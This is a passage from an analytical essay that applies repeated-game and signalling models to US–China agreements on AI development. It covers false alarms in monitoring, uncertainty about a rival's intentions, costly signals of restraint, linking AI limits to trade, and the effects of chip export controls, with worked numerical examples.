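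A shorter punishment always deters less, so it cannot protect an agreement that grim trigger fails to protect. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, no period of racing is long enough to deter cheating. The states would need a harsher punishment, better evidence or a smaller gain from cheating. For example, if sanctions lowered the accused state's payoff by a further 2 per period during the race, a punishment of three periods would be enough. The sanctions would also hurt the state that imposed them, and it would sometimes have to impose them on a rival it believed innocent.

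A graduated response could begin with questions and a second inspection, and lead to punishment only if that inspection confirmed the breach. Suppose each inspection detects 90% of cheating and wrongly flags a complying state 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to find a breach would catch 81% of cheating and reduce false alarms to 1%. Under grim trigger, the expected loss from cheating would rise from 4.2 to 10.2, which would make cooperation stable again.

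This calculation assumes that both checks take place in the same period and that their errors are independent. If the second check took longer, a cheat could keep collecting T in the meantime. If two inspectors relied on the same satellite images, both could misread them. A second check is therefore most useful when it is quick and draws on different evidence, such as chip records if the first check measured electricity use.

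Gradual responses also encourage a state to cheat in small steps. If a minor breach brings only a warning, a state might exceed a computing limit slightly, accept the warning and do it again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a related problem, in which more precise information can weaken deterrence unless the defender has committed to a response in advance. Suppose a defender used to retaliate after any alarm, but better intelligence now divides alarms into "probable" and "certain" attacks. It may stop retaliating after the probable ones, and attacks will then become more common until the defender is willing to respond to probable alarms again.

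### Alarms that only one side sees

The calculations above assume that both states know when an alarm has gone off. If only the accuser knows, its rival may mistake the punishment for an unprovoked breach. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a misunderstanding, meaning that one side does not know what the other has seen.

In their repeated model, both states want to cooperate with a peaceful rival, but each fears the other might be permanently hostile. They take turns to move first, and the second state sometimes mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one. If both can see that this has happened, the first state understands why the reply was hostile. It keeps making peaceful moves until the other reads one correctly, so two peaceful states are certain to cooperate eventually.

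If the first state doesn't know it was misread, it sees only a hostile reply and becomes more suspicious. Its own hostile response then seems to confirm the other's original fear. Under some conditions, one misreading in the first period leads to permanent conflict between two states that both wanted peace. One such condition is that errors are rare, because states then find a hostile signal more convincing. The states in this model consider only their immediate payoffs. More patient governments would have a stronger reason to find out whether a mistake had occurred.

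Secret alarms also weaken deterrence directly. An accuser that believes its rival has complied would rather ignore an alarm than start a damaging conflict, and if nobody else saw the alarm, ignoring it doesn't hurt the accuser's credibility. The rival can anticipate this and cheat. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that a tripwire, a fixed level of evidence that triggers a response, can work between patient states if both can see the evidence and the strongest signals are very informative. Governments might make the evidence visible to both sides by sharing their monitoring data through a joint body, though each would risk revealing how it obtained its evidence.

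## Not knowing what a rival wants

Even a government that knows exactly what its rival has done cannot be sure what the rival will do next. Suppose one government intends to keep a cap on computing power for as long as its rival does, while another intends to break the cap once doing so is to its advantage. Both comply in the first year, so inspectors would find no violations by either.

Game theorists treat not knowing what a rival wants as uncertainty about the rival's type. In the simplest version, the rival is either a conditional cooperator, which plays grim trigger, or an exploiter, which always defects. The exploiter need not be malicious. Two governments with the payoffs of the running example (T = 7.6, R = 3.2, P = 2.4, S = 1.2) would be different types if one had a discount factor of 0.95 and the other had a discount factor of 0.5 because it expected the race to end soon.

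### How much trust cooperation needs

Suppose a state plays grim trigger without knowing its rival's type. If the rival is an exploiter, the state gets S instead of P for one period and is then in the same race it would have been in anyway. Trusting an exploiter therefore lowers the state's total payoff by P − S = 1.2.

If the rival is a conditional cooperator, the state gets R in every period, whereas by defecting it would have got T once and P ever after. Its gain from cooperating is

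(R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − P).

At δ = 0.9 this is 8 − 5.2 = 2.8. Cooperating then gains 2.8 if the rival is a conditional cooperator and loses 1.2 if it is not, so it is worthwhile when the probability of a conditional cooperator is above 1.2/(1.2 + 2.8), or 30%.

| Discount factor | Gain if the rival is a conditional cooperator | Loss if it is an exploiter | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 70% |
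| 0.90 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 10.8 | 1.2 | 10% |

Patience and trust can therefore substitute for each other. The loss from wrongly trusting a rival is immediate, so it doesn't depend on the discount factor, but the gain from rightly trusting one grows with patience. Testing a rival can therefore be worthwhile for a patient government even if it thinks the rival is probably hostile. Below a discount factor of about 0.85, however, testing isn't worthwhile no matter how much the government trusts its rival.

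Slower detection raises the trust required. If each side took two periods to notice cheating instead of one, the threshold at δ = 0.95 would rise from 10% to 29%.

A state needs much more confidence in its rival when misplaced trust could cause a lasting loss, and patience is then a poorer substitute for that confidence. Suppose the rival, but not the state itself, could turn one period of cheating into a permanent lead that left the state with a payoff of 1.2 for ever. The state would then need to be 81% confident at δ = 0.9 and 69% confident at δ = 0.95. More patience would lower the threshold further, but never below 60%.

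An exploiter that always defects is also easy to deal with, since it reveals itself in the first period. A cleverer one would cooperate for a while and wait for a better opportunity to defect.

### Reassurance by costly signals

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built the standard model of how two states could identify each other despite this kind of deception. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version with simple numbers. (A security dilemma is a situation in which states that want only to be safe arm themselves and so frighten each other.)

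In their version, both types of state get 0 from mutual defection and −1 from cooperating alone. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from defecting alone, as in a Stag Hunt. A hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from defecting alone, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each state knows its own type and believes the other is benign with probability t.

The states play two rounds, and α measures the stakes of the first relative to the second. In the second round, a hostile state always defects, and a benign one cooperates only if trust, t, is at least 50%. If trust starts below that, benign states will cooperate in the second round only if something in the first raises it enough.

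A hostile state that cooperates in the first round gives up α, whichever type it faces, but may fool a benign rival into cooperating in the second round, which is worth 2t on average. It therefore defects at once, and reveals itself, if α is at least 2t. A benign state that cooperates in the first round gains α if its rival is also benign, loses α if its rival is hostile, and can expect a further 2t from cooperation in the second round. It cooperates if α is at most 2t/(1 − 2t).

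| Initial trust | Smallest stakes that expose a hostile state | Largest stakes a benign state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

When the stakes are between the two limits, cooperation in the first round proves that a state is benign. Hostile states sometimes cooperate as a trap when the stakes are below the lower limit, and no state cooperates when the stakes are above the upper one.

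Kydd concluded that two benign states can always find a suitable signal, however little they trust each other at first. He reasoned that being exploited hurts benign and hostile states equally, but only a hostile state gives up a chance to exploit the other by cooperating. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, reply that the right conditions hardly ever arise. The table partly supports both views. Some range of first steps always works, but at 1% trust the two governments would have to set the value of theirs to within about 2%, far more precisely than anyone could estimate it. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory test, signals had an effect in the direction Kydd predicted, but a much weaker one.

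The model can also be used to judge early agreements on AI. An exploiter would give up almost nothing by joining a hotline for AI incidents, like the one Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026, so joining is weak evidence of a government's type. Halting a large training run for a month under inspection would be stronger evidence.

But α is the size of the first round's stakes relative to the second's, and at 20% trust it must be at least 40%. If the second round decides who gets a decisive strategic advantage, it is hard to think of an early concession large enough.

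### How a little doubt can sustain cooperation

If both players know which round is the last and are sure that the other is purely selfish, cooperation unravels backwards from that round. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a slight doubt about whether the other player is purely selfish can delay the unravelling until near the end.

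In their main model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round, mutual defection 0, defecting alone 1.5 and cooperating alone −1. With n rounds left, the uncertain player could cooperate until the last round and then defect, switching earlier only if the other defected. Against tit-for-tat, this plan would earn n − 1 more than always defecting. Against a rival that defected at once, it would earn 1 less. So the plan beats constant defection if the chance of tit-for-tat is above 1/n, which is 10% with ten rounds left and 1% with a hundred.

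A selfish rival then has good reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because its first unprovoked defection would reveal that it is selfish and end the cooperation. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate for most of a long game. Near the end, too few rounds remain to make protecting the cooperation worthwhile, and one of them defects.

Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs above and a doubt of 10%, their formula confines defection to roughly the last 73 rounds, if the players avoid equilibria that both could improve on. They say the limit is loose, so cooperation could break down much later. Still, a three-year race with monthly rounds would have only 36 rounds, so the theorem would not guarantee cooperation in any of them.

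The doubt can be very indirect. Suppose a government knows that its rival is selfish, but the rival isn't sure the government knows. The rival keeps pretending to be a tit-for-tat player, and the government pretends to believe it, because both do better that way.

Whether doubt sustains cooperation also depends on what the players are unsure about. In a second model, each player suspects that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to defecting alone, as in a Stag Hunt. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then possible but no longer assured, because even a player with Stag Hunt preferences defects if it expects the other to defect. If only one player is suspected of having these preferences, both defect in every round. A government hoping to benefit from its reputation would therefore do better to be known for matching its rival's behaviour than for liking cooperation.

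Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, later found that the reputation model predicted behaviour in the laboratory well. Its weakness as a model of AI is that every round has the same stakes. A betrayal near the end costs the victim 1, like any other. In a race for superintelligence, the last rounds may decide everything, and a government that expected a ruinous betrayal then would want to defect first. That would bring the breakdown forward, perhaps to the beginning. (The paper also rules out profitable turn-taking, which the running example allows, though Kreps and colleagues say that much of their analysis can be adapted.)

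### What an informed player should give away

The general theory of repeated games with hidden types came out of arms control. In 1964 the consulting firm Mathematica began working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on the negotiations with the Soviet Union in Geneva. In Hart's *An interview with Robert Aumann* (2006), the mathematician Robert Aumann recalls that he and his colleague Michael Maschler were struck that the talks took place again and again and that neither side knew how many weapons the other had. An American proposal might reveal something about the American arsenal, which would affect what the Soviet Union did in later rounds.

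Aumann and his co-workers worked on the problem of gradual disarmament. As they described it, neither side knew what a given agreement would be worth to it. Their reports, written with Richard Stearns between 1966 and 1968, circulated among game theorists as bootleg copies until MIT Press published them in 1995.

The reports deal mainly with zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An example in Renault (2018), *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, can be read as a contest between an attacker and a defender. Only one of two sites is valuable, and only the attacker knows which. The defender can guard only one site per period. The attacker gains 1 whenever it hits the valuable site while that site is unguarded.

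If the attacker targets the valuable site in the first period, it has an even chance of success. The defender then knows which site to guard, so the attacker gains nothing in later periods. If the attacker instead picks a site at random every period, it gains an average of 1/4 per period forever, so in a long game it should not use its information at all.

Sometimes the informed player does best by revealing only part of what it knows. In another of Renault's examples, it gets 0 in the long run if it reveals everything and 0 if it reveals nothing. It does better by picking one of its two actions at the start and repeating it for ever, with a 75% chance of picking the one that suits the true situation. Its opponent's confidence about the situation then rises from 50% to 75%. At that level of confidence, the response that used to lose the opponent nothing on average loses it 1 per period, and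 no other response loses less. The informed player therefore gets an average of 1.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all such games with one informed player, and Aumann summarized it as "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it". Let u(p) be what the informed player can get by ignoring its information when its opponent holds the belief p. By revealing part of what it knows, the informed player can move its opponent to different beliefs, as long as these average out to p, and its payoff is then the average of u over them. The highest such average is the most it can get in the long run.

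This result is fairly reassuring about exploiters in a long relationship. A government that secretly means to exploit an agreement gains only by doing something a conditional cooperator would not do, and its rival learns from this each time. However, the theorem is about long-run averages, in which an attacker's success in the first period counts for almost nothing. A state that needed to exploit the agreement only once to gain a decisive strategic advantage could hide its type until being found out no longer mattered.

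When players share some interests, an informed player may want to reveal what it knows but may have trouble being believed. In a review of the collected reports, Sorin notes that the last one describes games in which both players would gain from cooperating but cannot do so in any equilibrium, because information is incomplete and cheating is possible.

### A promise to hold back after winning

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply signalling theory to a state that may gain a decisive strategic advantage. They ask whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. If it could not, a rival might start a preventive war before the United States gained the advantage.

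The model has three steps. First, the United States learns whether it is restrained or aggressive and sends a signal. Next, the rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Suppose that each side would lose 10 in a war and that the rival would lose 100 if the United States exploited it. An aggressive United States would gain 50 from exploiting the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. Because 10 is a tenth of 100, the rival will hold off from war only if it is at least 90% sure that it won't be exploited. If war were more damaging, the rival would accept a higher risk of exploitation.

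Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal:

| Signal | When the United States pays | Does it restrain an aggressive United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands, such as a public promise | only if it breaks its word | yes, if the penalty is at least 50 |
| Sunk cost | at once, whatever it does later | no |
| Instalment cost | later, whatever it does | no |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | at once, with a refund if it keeps its word | yes, if the deposit is at least 50 |

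Sunk costs fail to distinguish an aggressive state from a restrained one because the aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding an early war. It would pay up to 60 to be left alone, because it saves 10 by avoiding the war and later gains 50 from domination. A restrained state would pay only 10, so any payment large enough to deter the aggressive state would deter the restrained one too. Once the advantage arrives, the money is already spent, so it gives an aggressive state no reason to keep its promise.

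Kydd's model gives the opposite answer because a hostile state in it can exploit its rival in the first round, so it gives something up by waiting. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a hostile state has nothing to exploit until the advantage arrives. Kydd's logic would apply if the United States passed up real opportunities before then, such as using a temporary lead in AI for cyberattacks on China, but these would have to be valuable compared with domination itself.

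A large enough penalty works without revealing whether the United States is aggressive. Both types make the same promise and keep it, so the rival doesn't need to know which one it faces. A penalty can also reveal the type, but only if an aggressive United States would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it could not use.

The main dispute is whether any penalty could be large enough. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a president's reputation would be a big enough penalty, because a dominant state could ignore foreign opinion and voters might not mind. Katzke and Futerman argue that no realistic commitment can match the stakes when a state's survival is at risk.

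A deposit avoids relying on reputation, but it has other problems. If the United States got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break its word. A sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and a dominant country might take the deposit back by force. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction, where American companies could use them remotely and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. An aggressive United States would then have to overpower its rival and the host at once.

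They also consider making exploitation impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. This approach would not require penalties, but users can often get around a model's refusals, and a rival could not easily rule out a second, secret system. Even an AI limited to civilian science might invent something with military uses.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure about the threat. Suppose China's leaders would attack if they saw at least a 10% chance that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. They think there is a 30% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it against them. The overall chance is 6%, so they would not attack. If American boasts about coming dominance raised the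 first estimate to 60%, the overall chance would be 12%, and they would attack.

The calculation also assumes that an attack would certainly prevent the advantage. If an attack had only an even chance of working, China would tolerate a risk of up to 20%. So if data centres are hard to destroy, the case for reassurance is weaker, although the case against preventive war is stronger.

### When intentions and leaders change

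One objection to all of these signals is that a government's type can change. Presidents leave office, and leaders may become more ambitious as they get closer to dominance. Patell and Guest accept this and add it to their model. If a restrained government may turn aggressive before it gains the advantage, its rival holds off only if the chance of this is at most the loss from war divided by the loss from being exploited. With the numbers above, that limit is again 10%. If each change of president brought a 5% chance of a lasting turn to aggression, the cumulative chance would be just under 10% after two changes and 14% after three.

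They say this can undo the equilibrium in which the United States ties its hands, but their argument doesn't fit that case. A penalty of at least 50 stops an aggressive government, so it would also stop a restrained one that later became aggressive. The 10% limit applies to reassurance that depends on the character of the current government, such as diplomatic assurances or the appointment of cautious officials.

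A change of leader can also undermine a penalty. A successor might value domination at 80 instead of 50, or might cancel the penalty before exploiting the advantage. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter the most ambitious leader who could plausibly come to power, and that leader must be unable to cancel it. Chips held abroad are harder to cancel than an American law. The promise may not have to last forever, though, because, as Patell and Guest point out, a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

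Changes of leadership do much less harm in an ordinary repeated game. In the running example, with one-year periods and δ = 0.95, cooperating with a known conditional cooperator is still the better choice if its chance of becoming a permanent exploiter is below about 8.6% a year, which amounts to 30% over a four-year presidential term. The state can tolerate this much risk because it suffers only one bad year before it responds to a betrayal. An agreement that keeps both sides well short of a decisive advantage would therefore require far less confidence in future leaders than a promise about how the winner will behave.

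## What linking AI to trade does to the incentives

In the models so far, two governments deal with each other only over AI. Governments also trade, and one that broke an AI agreement could lose trade as well. Issue linkage means making behaviour on one issue depend on behaviour on another. It can sustain an AI agreement that would fail on its own, but it also allows a dispute over one issue to damage cooperation on the other.

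### How trade can enforce an AI agreement

Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, slightly too low to sustain cooperation in the running example (T = 7.6, R = 3.2, P = 2.4, S = 1.2). A state that cheats on AI gains 4.4 at once, and its later losses are worth only 3.2 today, so the agreement fails.

Suppose the same two states also play a trade game in every period, with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. A state that cheats on trade, say by imposing a forbidden tariff, gains 2 at once but loses 2 in every later period. Those losses are worth 8 today, so the trade agreement holds easily.

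The states could agree that a breach of either agreement ends both. A cheat would then do best to break both at once:

| | Immediate gain from cheating | Future loss | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4.4 | 3.2 | no |
| Trade alone | 2.0 | 8.0 | yes |
| AI and trade linked | 6.4 | 11.2 | yes |

The loss from breaking the trade agreement exceeds the gain by 6. For the AI agreement, the loss is 1.2 less than the gain, so putting a fifth of this trade at risk would be enough to make up the difference. With all of it at risk, the minimum discount factor for the AI agreement falls from 0.85 to 0.70.

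Trade could also help sustain cooperation near the end of a race. If AI development were in its last round but trade would continue, a state that broke both agreements would gain 6.4 but lose 8 in trade. Neither state would cheat in the last round, so cooperation would not unravel backwards from it. However, the threat of losing trade would not deter a state that expected to win so decisively that it could dictate the terms of trade.

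Slow detection remains a problem. Suppose an AI breach takes two periods to come to light. A country that cheats can develop in secret in the first period, then also break the trade agreement in the second, just before its rival finds out. It gains about 9.5 and loses about 9.0, so the linked agreement fails.

Linkage also makes the injured state more tempted to forgive a breach, because if it punished the breach, it would lose 2 per period in trade on top of the 0.8 from renewed racing.

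### When linkage creates new deterrence

The theory of linkage began with price-fixing. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) studied when firms that meet in several markets find it easier to collude. They found that linking identical markets makes no difference under standard assumptions. The same holds for two copies of the running example. At δ = 0.8, a state that cheated on both would gain 8.8 and lose 6.4, double the figures for one. Linkage can't help here because it works by using slack in one agreement to support another, and neither agreement has any.

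Slack can arise when one market moves faster than the other. In an example from *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas 1998), two firms can collude in one market if their discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5. In a second market, they discount each period by δ², as if they met half as often, so δ must be at least 0.71. Linking the markets lets them collude in both if δ is at least 0.62. Trade and AI may differ in the same way, because a government can usually see a new tariff at once but might need months to find a secret training run.

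Linkage can do more than transfer slack between agreements if the value of one issue depends on the other. Spagnolo (1999), in *Essays on Managerial Incentives and Product-Market Competition*, studied players for whom each extra unit of payoff matters less than the last, so a second gain from cheating adds less than the first and a second punishment hurts more. If a government's utility is the square root of its total payoff, two separate copies of the running example each need a δ of about 0.82, but linked copies need only 0.80. Between those values, linkage sustains two agreements that would both fail separately. The improvement is small here, and it disappears if governments value payoffs in proportion to their size.

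*Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) considers policies that affect each other directly, such as a tariff on cars and a pollution tax on making them. If the policies are instead independent, linking them strengthens the agreement that was harder to enforce and weakens the other. Governments get higher environmental standards but must accept higher tariffs. This tradeoff does not appear in the worked example because its trade agreement has spare enforcement power and each state either cooperates fully or not at all.

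In Limão's model, linkage can improve both agreements if the policies are strategic complements, meaning a higher tariff makes a higher pollution tax more worthwhile, and vice versa. They are complements only if pollution crosses borders, governments care enough about it, and industry lobbies are not too powerful.

*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* finds that linkage adds deterrence when issues are substitutes and weakens it when they are complements. It uses those terms to describe how governments value outcomes, while Limão uses them to describe how policies interact, so the apparent contradiction between the two comes from the terminology. In both analyses, linkage helps when a government would gain less from cheating on every issue at once than the total it would gain from cheating on each separately.

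AI and trade in ordinary goods such as soybeans are probably close to independent, so linking them would mostly shift spare incentive to cooperate from one issue to the other. Trade in AI chips is different because a state that loses its chip supply also gains less from racing to develop AI.

### False alarms and trade disputes

Thomas also shows how linkage can make cooperation more fragile. Suppose firms collude in two markets, and each market has a 1/4 chance of a slump that looks like cheating. If the firms treat the markets separately, collusion collapses in both with probability 1/16. If a slump in either market ends collusion in both, that probability rises to 7/16.

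Similar arithmetic applies to an AI agreement that depends on trade. At δ = 0.8, the trade agreement alone is worth 10 more to each state than a permanent trade war. Suppose AI monitors catch 90% of cheating, trade breaches are always visible, and a false alarm about AI ends both agreements. If e is the chance per period of a false alarm about either state, the linked agreements are worth

2.8/(1 − 0.8(1 − e))

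more than losing both. This is 14 without false alarms, 11.7 if e is 5%, and 10 if e is 10%. Above 10%, the states would do better to protect their trade and accept an AI race, even though linkage would continue to deter cheating until e reached about 13%.

They could reduce the damage by risking less trade. With 5% false alarms, putting 43% of the trade at risk would be enough to deter cheating, and the two agreements would then be worth 12.6 instead of 11.7. If the AI agreement can survive by itself, extra trade penalties may do harm without any benefit. Thomas proves something similar for firms. When they can already sustain some collusion in a market with false alarms, linking it to a market without false alarms doesn't raise their profits.

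A trade dispute unrelated to AI could also bring down the AI agreement. Once trade cooperation has ended, the states in the example have no trade left to lose. Each would gain 4.4 by cheating on AI and lose only 3.2 later, so the AI agreement collapses even if neither government regards the dispute as a breach of it. An AI agreement enforced through trade can therefore last only as long as the trade relationship, and Washington and Beijing have had little more than a truce in their trade conflict since 2025.

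### Paying a state to accept limits

Linking issues can offer countries gains as well as threaten them with punishment. Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, distinguishes two kinds of linkage. Countries can use one issue to punish cheating on another, or they can bargain over both in a single deal, in which each side makes a concession the other values more.

Suppose AI restraint lowers China's payoff by 1 per period and raises the United States' payoff by 3, while opening the American market lowers the United States' payoff by 1 and raises China's by 3. Neither government would make its concession without getting something in return. If they exchange concessions, each gains 2 per period, and they can sustain the exchange if the discount factor δ is at least 1/3. Limão describes a 1994 model by Cesar and de Zeeuw with this structure, where cooperation is possible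 only if the two issues are linked.

Trade concessions can even persuade a state that prefers an open race to join the regime. In Aldana's example, which is mislabeled as a Prisoner's Dilemma, state B is in Deadlock because it gets 3.4 per period from a mutual race and 3.2 from the regime. State A gets 2.4 from the race and 3.2 from the regime. If A made trade concessions that raised B's payoff by 0.5 per period and lowered its own by the same amount, both would prefer the regime by 0.3.

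That payment would make B willing to sign but would do little to stop it from cheating. B would still gain 5.8 by breaking the AI agreement once, so it would comply only if δ were at least 0.95. Adding the trade game as a punishment lowers that threshold to 0.77. A deal with a reluctant state may therefore need linkage both as payment and as punishment. If both states were in Deadlock, no payment would help, because neither would gain anything from the regime that it could use to pay the other.

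Governments may also disagree about whether to link the issues. Conconi summarizes a model of trade and global pollution by Copeland in which countries that export polluting goods want a binding free-trade deal before they negotiate over pollution, because the deal strengthens their position in the later talks. A country seeking advanced chips has a similar reason to settle its access to them before negotiating over AI. Once it had the chips, it would have less to fear if the AI talks failed.

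### Do linked treaties work?

The most direct statistical evidence comes from military alliances. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, used matched cases from successful and failed European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945 to compare talks with and without an offer of trade cooperation. Such offers made agreement substantially more likely. A related University of Michigan dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, estimates the increase at 36 percentage points. But Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, extended the analysis back to 1815 and found that trade offers had no positive effect before 1860.

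Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, tested whether states keep linked agreements by studying buffer states, which lie between two countries that are at war or recently were. Their allies have strong reasons to abandon them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies, fewer attacks by outsiders, and fewer invasions or occupations than those in other alliances.

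These findings support the theory, but governments choose when to offer trade and may offer it mainly to partners they already trust. Matching can correct only for differences recorded in the data. Allies also usually share an enemy, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain two rivals. The United States' attempt at linkage with the Soviet Union during détente is a closer parallel, but it is only one case.

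Outside security, *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements* (Abman, Lundberg and Ruta, 2024) used satellite data to show that environmental clauses limited deforestation after trade agreements came into force. Felled trees are far easier to detect by satellite than the computations a data centre is running.

Linked commitments can also lack legal force. Conconi cites a comparison of 14 European Union and 14 American trade agreements. The European ones contained almost four times as many commitments on matters outside the World Trade Organization's rules, but many of them were not legally enforceable. A clause on AI safety in a trade deal would not change incentives unless a breach put some trade at risk.

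### Clubs with trade penalties

Limits on dangerous AI, like cuts in carbon emissions, protect even countries that contribute nothing, but members of an agreement can withhold trade benefits from outsiders. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed using trade this way in a climate club, whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, agreements without penalties attracted few countries, but a fairly small tariff could sustain a large club at modest carbon prices.

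Several AI proposals link cooperation to trade in a similar way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a Secure Chips Agreement that would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced AI chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a plan by Trager and others for an international organization that would certify whether states meet safety standards, with trade as the incentive to comply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes economic sanctions among the first responses to a state found working towards superintelligence.

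The climate club depends on a large group of members facing each outsider separately. That could work for AI with smaller states that want American chips, but it fits China poorly because China's economy is large enough to make retaliation very damaging. Members must also be willing to impose the penalty. A moderate tariff can benefit a large importer by pushing down the price it pays, but a country that embargoes chips loses sales. The American controls already depend on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which have their own firms to consider.

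A club can harm outsiders even if they pose no threat. Conconi describes a model in which a large country gives a small partner lower tariffs in return for concessions on non-trade issues. The large country then raises its tariffs on everyone else to make the partner's lower rate more valuable. A chip club could have the same reason to tighten controls on non-members.

### Chip controls change the AI game itself

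Losing access to advanced chips affects how well a state can race, unlike the loss of trade in the worked example. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. These controls are partly a bargaining tool, but they also change both countries' payoffs from developing AI.

Aldana's formula gives a sense of the possible effects. Suppose the two states begin with the running example's payoffs, in which each values its own project at 4.4 and expects a harm of 2 from its rival's. Now suppose effective controls reduce the value of China's project to 3 and the harm the United States expects from it to 1:

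| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either state before the controls | 7.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| China after the controls | 6.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Chicken |
| United States after the controls | 7.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 | Deadlock |

China becomes more willing to accept limits, even one-sided ones, but the United States no longer wants an agreement because it would rather race a weakened rival. If the effects were smaller, the United States would still be in a Prisoner's Dilemma but would have less to lose from a race. Controls can therefore strengthen the American bargaining position while making the United States less interested in a deal. The sizes of these changes are invented, but their direction would be the same whenever controls make a rival's project less threatening.

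Offering to lift the controls in return for safety commitments creates the opposite problem. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower with more computing power needs less time to catch up in secret. The table below keeps the follower six months behind at the start of the pause:

| Speed of the follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Time to catch up with a halted leader | Last month in which the agreement holds |
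|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 100%, with equal computing power | 4.4 months | never |

Offering advanced chips in exchange for restraint could thus undermine that restraint. Deterring cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring in the equal-power case as in the first row, though halving the cost of monitoring would allow an agreement to start. Tighter controls would help less than this comparison might suggest. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends its catch-up time only from 12 to 13.5 months, because in Gan's scenario most of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Halving the spread of ideas extends it to 14.9 months.

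Developers also adapt. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models using H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American rules. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats this as part of a wider shift towards models that need less computing power. As China learns to do without American chips, it has less to lose if the United States withholds them.

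Conditional access also requires someone to check what buyers do with the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume someone can verify the end use, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power, but the controls themselves provide no way to do any of this. A seller also cannot take back chips it has delivered, so it can only threaten to withhold future supplies. Cloud access would be easier to cut off, but buyers might refuse it because it would leave them more vulnerable.

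*GPS-Bench* (2026), a simulation of chip-control talks, suggests which bargains might be easier to reach. AI agents represented governments and companies, following instructions based on each one's documented record and aims. When they could choose their partners freely, they formed 77 coalitions, none of which crossed the divide between the United States and China. When each agent had to include a rival partner, 37 of 72 coalitions crossed it. Some proposed exchanging computing power for safety commitments, and others proposed a verified category of less powerful chips or an exemption for older ones, but the most advanced chips remained excluded. Because the agents followed assigned roles, this is weak evidence about real negotiators. Still, limiting the bargain to weaker chips makes sense in Gan's model, because they would give China a supply it could lose but would shorten its catch-up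 time less than the most advanced chips would.

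## How ideology and political institutions enter the models

In most of the models so far, a government cares only about its own payoff and answers to nobody at home. Ideology can change how a government values an outcome or what it believes about its rival. Political institutions affect which agreements it can sign and how long it is likely to keep them.

### Wanting to be ahead

A hostile government may count its rival's losses as gains. Suppose each state subtracts k times the other's payoff from its own, where k is between 0 and 1. Aldana's Chicken example in *A Theory of International AI Coordination* has T = 4.1, R = 3.6, S = −0.9 and P = −4. A state that cooperates alone gets −0.9 while its rival gets 4.1, so it now values that outcome at −0.9 − 4.1k. Mutual defection gives both states −4, which each now values at −4 + 4k. Defecting against a defector therefore becomes the better choice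 when

−4 + 4k > −0.9 − 4.1k,

which simplifies to 8.1k > 3.1, or k above about 0.38.

| k | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.10 | 3.60 | −4.00 | −0.90 | Chicken |
| 0.2 | 4.28 | 2.88 | −3.20 | −1.72 | Chicken |
| 0.5 | 4.55 | 1.80 | −2.00 | −2.95 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | −5.00 | zero-sum |

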